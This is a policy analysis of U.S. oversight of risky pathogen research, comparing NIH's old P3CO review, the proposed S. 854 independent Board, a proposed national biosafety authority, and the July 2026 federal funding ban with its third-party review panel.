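Defenders of NIH attribute the small number of referrals to the narrow P3CO definition. It covered only the enhancement of pathogens already thought capable of causing a pandemic, so a bat virus with no record of infecting people could fall outside it even if an experiment was meant to test whether it could. In their view, the staff applied the rule as written, and the remedy was a broader rule, which the White House issued in 2024.

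Defenders also argue that NIH's staff know the viruses, the methods and the laboratories, and that an outside body would have to find people who know them equally well but have no stake in the work. Wolinetz had sat on the P3CO panel, yet told Paul that she did not know enough virology to say whether the Wuhan experiments should have come before it. Her answer exasperated Paul, but it is a fair reason to be wary of panels of generalists. The EcoHealth emails weaken the argument somewhat, because the specialists in them relied on the grantee's account and guessed at the select agent rules.

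Funding agencies also do not always lean toward approval. ASPR, which pays for the development of vaccines and drugs, told GAO that it does not fund gain-of-function research. Supporters of the bill could reply that ASPR gives up little by refusing, because such experiments are not part of its work, whereas the infectious disease institute exists partly to study how pathogens spread and cause disease.

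The evidence confirms that the funding agency controlled what the panel saw, and that the NSABB could not call in a proposal or block a grant. It is still unknown whether the institute's interest in its own research changed its decisions. The EcoHealth case is consistent with bias, carelessness or a literal reading of a narrow rule, and it may not be typical, since it is famous because of what later happened in Wuhan. Supporters can fairly answer that conflict-of-interest rules do not usually require proof of bias. A judge who owns shares in a company, for example, steps aside from its case without anyone having to show that the shares would have affected the verdict.

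A better test would have reviewers with no stake in the grants apply the old definition to a sample of the pathogen proposals that the institute funded without referral. The definition was the main problem if they flagged very few, whereas many flags would mean that staff had referred too few proposals, though the reviewers would still have to work out why. GAO and the inspector general have the access to do this, but neither has published such a study.

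## The case against this board, and other designs for independent review

The most detailed criticism of the bill comes from people who work in biosafety and biosecurity. Gregory Koblentz directs the biodefense program at George Mason University, David Gillum oversees research compliance at the University of Nevada, Reno, and Rebecca Moritz is a past president of ABSA International, a biosafety association. In *A Risky Review of Research* (2024), they concluded that the September 2024 substitute improved on the original bill but was still deeply flawed. Most of their objections also apply to S. 854, which is nearly identical to the substitute.

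They credited the substitute with adding a biosafety expert, an emergency route and a clearer definition of high-risk research. They also judged its scope narrower than that of the White House's 2024 policy. But they worried about how far the Board could act outside that definition.

### Reach over ordinary biology

Koblentz and colleagues argued that the Board would control all federally funded life sciences research, on which agencies spent $42.5 billion in 2020. They repeated an earlier complaint that the Board could veto a project whether or not it was high-risk. That was true of the July 2024 text, but it is harder to defend of S. 854. Under that bill, the Board could call in any proposal and freeze the award, but its mission and its eleven factors concern only high-risk research. The natural reading is that the Board would have to release a project it found was not high-risk.

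The Board would make the final decision on what counts as high-risk research, and its 120-day deadline applies only to research in that category. A harmless project that the Board had called in for review would have no clear deadline, so a slow or hostile Board could delay it for a long time without refusing it. A short time limit for classifying such projects would mostly solve this problem.

Critics also object that the Board could widen its own jurisdiction by majority vote and write its review procedures without asking for public comment. They are probably right about public comment, because federal law usually requires agencies to seek it on new rules but exempts rules about grants.

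In her July 2024 testimony, former NIH official Carrie Wolinetz warned against rigid frameworks that could not keep up with new threats, and predicted that AI would make pathogen lists obsolete sooner as a way to identify risk. Under the bill, the Board could add a pathogen to the list but has no stated power to remove one. The bill also uses the select agent list as it stands on the day of enactment, so a bacterium that the government later removed from that list would still be a select agent under the bill.

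Wolinetz also urged senators to consider the risk of leaving research undone, since scientists rarely know in advance whether or when an experiment will prove useful. Under the U.S. Senate text, the Board must consider whether a project has "a high probability of producing benefits for public health". This is only one factor, and the Board would also weigh any benefits it could reasonably anticipate. But few basic studies could meet that standard, and a cautious majority could use it to turn down almost anything exploratory.

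### Paperwork and delay

Agencies would have to review and certify even applicants' attestations that their work is not high-risk. Koblentz and colleagues expected this to make agencies scrutinize every proposal they receive. The duty is somewhat lighter, because it falls on an agency "making an award" and NIH turns down most applications, but it is still heavy. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority to Safeguard U.S. Leadership* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a rival body, reports that NIH makes more than 58,000 research awards a year. If each award required a notice, each of the Board's 25 staff would receive about nine every working day from NIH alone.

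The bill punishes only officials who knowingly break the certification rules, so officials who make honest mistakes should be safe. But a program officer who could lose a security clearance may not want to risk a dispute over what "knowingly" means. Agencies will have to do much of the certification work anyway, since the July 2026 policy also requires them to review the attestations on all proposals they are considering for funding.

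The critics' best-known estimate, that the Board could delay a project by an extra 150 days, or five months, is too high. It adds the agency's 30 days' notice to the Board's 120 days of review, but under S. 854 both periods start with the notice. If NIH notifies the Board on 1 March of an award planned for 31 March, the Board must vote by 29 June. A vote on that date would delay the award by about 90 days, plus up to five more while the executive director informs NIH. Thirty days is also only the minimum notice, so NIH could avoid almost all of the delay by notifying the Board four months before the planned award.

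This calculation assumes that the Board meets its deadlines, and the bill sets no penalty for missing them. Koblentz and colleagues made a better point when they warned that nervous applicants and agencies might label ordinary projects high-risk to protect themselves. That would lengthen the queue and make the Board more likely to run late.

### Who could serve, and who could lean on them

Koblentz and colleagues feared that the conflict-of-interest rules would exclude scientists who had done high-risk research, leaving a Board without the experience to judge it. But for eight of the nine seats, such research would count only as a potential conflict, and recusal might be enough. Only the executive director would be barred outright. The ban on recent federal employees may exclude more useful people, such as CDC scientists who have spent their careers in high-containment laboratories.

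The bill would bar the Board's staff, but oddly not its voting members, from taking part in any federally funded research. A member who is a virologist with a large NIH grant might therefore vote on a competitor's proposal, unless the Board's own conflict-of-interest criteria or general ethics law prevented it.

The objection about political pressure is stronger. Two congressional committees would have access to any record the Board created or received, with no exception for pending cases. The Board would also have to answer any member of Congress's request for information within 30 days. Its files would contain unpublished grant applications, which agencies keep confidential to protect the applicants' ideas, and sometimes details of dangerous methods. A committee chair could read a proposal before the Board voted on it and denounce it on television. The bill forbids agency employees from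 influencing the Board's decisions on research their agency funds, but it places no such limit on members of Congress.

The critics suspected that one provision, which would let the Board audit research funded before the bill becomes law, had a partisan purpose: to reopen the EcoHealth case. The provision is oddly worded, because the audit would check whether an agency had complied with a law that did not yet exist. Democrats will control both committees from January 2027, so access to the files would not favor Paul's party, though that would do little to reassure scientists whose applications are in them.

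### Could the President fire the members?

The bill would allow the President to remove board members only for cause, but this protection would probably not survive a court challenge. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held by 6 to 3 that Congress could not give the same protection to members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had supported such protections. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. On the same day, the Court upheld the protection of Federal Reserve governors because of that institution's distinct history, but a new board could not make that argument.

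It would be hard to persuade this Court that the Board would exercise no executive power. Defenders could argue that the Board's rulings would bind government agencies, whereas the Court described executive power as carrying out a law against private parties and declined to set the outer limits of that power. But the Board could also issue regulations, and its votes would decide which universities received public money.

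The way Board members are appointed may be a second constitutional problem. Senior federal officers need the Senate's consent, and Congress can waive this only for "inferior" officers, who work under a superior other than the President. Eight of the Board's nine members would not need confirmation, yet no superior could overrule their votes. The July 2024 text required confirmation for every member, so the problem seems to come from a change in the substitute meant to get the Board running sooner.

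The bill could still work without the removal protection. The FTC continued to exist after *Slaughter*, and the Board would still be independent of NIH, which is what most supporters want, though not of the White House. A President who favored a project could replace the members who opposed it, and one who opposed all such research could remove every member, because the funding ban would continue with nobody there to lift it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could limit a President's influence over commissions by requiring a quorum or a supermajority. For this Board, a quorum rule would make it easier for the President to stop all approvals, since he or she would need to fire fewer people.

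### A regulator for every laboratory

Koblentz and colleagues predicted that some scientists would avoid the Board by turning to private or foreign funders, who might ask fewer questions about safety. The bill would not prevent this, since it covers only federal money. NIH's guidelines on genetic engineering offer a partial remedy. Wolinetz explains that they apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH support for it, no matter who pays for the experiment.

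Snyder and colleagues would go much further. Their group includes Gerald Parker, the former NSABB chair, and Robert Kadlec, who ran ASPR during the first Trump administration. In January 2025 they proposed an independent authority that would regulate all potentially high-risk life sciences work in the United States, whoever funded it. The authority would report to the President and would be separate from every department that funds, conducts or promotes the research. By their count, at least eight programs in four agencies now share the job.

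The authority would take over the select agent program and permits to import pathogens. It would register and inspect laboratories, and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. The screening would cover purchases like the one Kevin Esvelt's team made in its test. The NSABB would move from NIH to the authority.

The authority would have less power than the Board over individual DURC experiments. Scientists' own institutions would review them, and the authority could overrule those reviews only in extreme circumstances. Under S. 854, the Board would vote on every federally funded DURC project involving a high-consequence pathogen. A panel inside the authority would review all work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, including animal and plant pathogens. Applicants could appeal the authority's decisions to a review board that included outside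 experts, while the bill provides only for a meeting between the agency and the Board.

The proposal also includes a semi-independent office, modeled on aviation, that would collect reports of accidents and near misses without punishing the people who sent them, except in cases such as recklessness or fraud. Wolinetz asked Congress for a similar system. She also suggested security training for scientists, more research into which laboratory precautions work, and publishing review committees' proceedings as soon as the agency had made its funding decision. These changes would make the existing system more open, but the funding agencies would still make the funding decisions.

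The old P3CO panel reviewed four projects in seven years. Snyder and colleagues cite a survey of 368 biosafety and biosecurity professionals at federally funded institutions, 53 of whom reported that their workplace did research that might create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. They concede that the survey probably overstates the total, because some respondents shared an employer and others may have misunderstood the definition. Even so, it is a reason to doubt that four was the right number. They calculate that if 50 institutions each started one such project a year, those projects would make up no more than 0.1 percent of NIH awards, which is close to Richard Ebright's estimate of the share of research the Board would review. The Board would also handle DURC, so it would have more than those 50 projects to review.

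The authority would be politically difficult to create because Congress would have to take programs away from CDC and the Department of Agriculture and regulate private companies for the first time in several areas. Snyder and colleagues report that several biosafety professionals were enthusiastic, while some researchers feared that new burdens would slow their work. They respond that Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have more unified oversight and still do excellent science. Strict rules and productive laboratories can therefore coexist, but these examples don't establish how burdensome the change would be in a country with far more laboratories.

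### From Executive Order 14292 to a funding ban

In May 2025, without waiting for Congress, the White House issued Executive Order 14292, which suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the 2024 policy. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter control of this research, cautiously supported the order, while other scientists found its wording vague and too broad. The replacement policy took more than 14 months. It is dated 20 July 2026, and NIH announced it eight days later.

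The Board would weigh risks and benefits case by case. The U.S. Government policy instead bans federal funding for one class of research and sends borderline proposals to an independent third-party review body (ITPRB). The ban covers research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible or changing its host range, if the result could seriously harm society. The policy has no list of pathogens, and the harm can be to farming, the economy or the environment as well as to health.

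Research is borderline, or "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, if experts think there is a more than trivial chance that it could have one of these outcomes. The policy does not define how a non-trivial chance differs from a substantial risk, yet that difference decides whether a project is reviewed or refused. The hypothetical virologist's bird flu study could easily be refused. If the experiment sets out to change the virus's host range and the result could be seriously harmful, NIH is barred from funding it, whereas the Board could approve it with safeguards. A footnote makes the ban less clear by stating that reviewers should weigh the potential benefits of research that contributes to vaccines and treatments.

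For a borderline proposal, the scientist first writes an attestation, which the university certifies. If the funding agency is interested, the scientist and a local committee prepare a full assessment of risks and benefits and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research. The ITPRB reviews these and makes a recommendation, and the agency decides. Violators may lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Award terms must also describe compliance as "material" to payment. That term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government or a whistleblower sue for triple damages.

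| | NSABB | ITPRB | The Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute, plus a charter that needs renewal every two years | Executive policy under Executive Order 14292 | Statute, if Congress passes the bill |
| Who sets it up | The HHS Secretary appoints members and NIH runs it | Federal funding agencies, jointly | The President appoints nine members |
| Force of its decisions | Advisory | Advisory | Binding on the funding agency |
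| Deadline for a review | None | 90 days where practicable; 30 if expedited | 120 days; in an emergency, the agency may fund temporarily after 15 |
| Audit power | None | Up to 25% of negative attestations a year | Any agency's certification records, with no cap |
| Who can abolish it | Congress | The White House, by changing the policy | Congress |

The name "independent third-party" overstates the independence of the ITPRB, because the funding agencies create the panel and can reject its advice. Its members will be officials and outside experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. They must have no conflicts of interest, but no rule expressly keeps NIH employees off the panel. The ITPRB improves on the old P3CO panel because it can check a large sample of the proposals that scientists declared harmless and must publish a yearly report on its recommendations. But a new president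 could abolish it, so Robert Redfield's argument for legislation still applies.

Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the ITPRB. It is unclear whether they met the deadline or who the members are. The policy gives two deadlines for the agencies' guidance, 120 days after issue in one section and 180 days in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the 120-day deadline, which fell in mid-November.

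These dates matter to scientists because NIH has paused the projects it flagged as potentially dangerous until both the guidance and the ITPRB are in place. Some of that work had already stopped more than a year before the policy came out, a far longer wait than the 150 days critics feared from the Board.

The policy leaves two large gaps. It bans only federal funding, and according to its first footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would take legislation. S. 854 would not stop all of it either. The policy also permits purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The rules apply once a scientist proposes to make the agent in a laboratory. The bill might cover such work earlier, because it counts bioinformatics as life sciences research and its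 definition of DURC includes dangerous information.

NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called the policy a "paradigm shift" and praised its independent assessments (Bhattacharya 2026, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*). ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, warned that shutting down the policy's broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to fund safer facilities and training instead, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported.

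Lipsitch thought agencies could implement the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Another critic quoted there believed the government meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The policy's text better supports Lipsitch's complaint, because so much depends on how officials interpret "substantial risk".

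S. 854 would not repeal the policy. If Congress passed the bill and the White House kept its ban, the Board could approve the virologist's bird flu study, but NIH still could not fund it.
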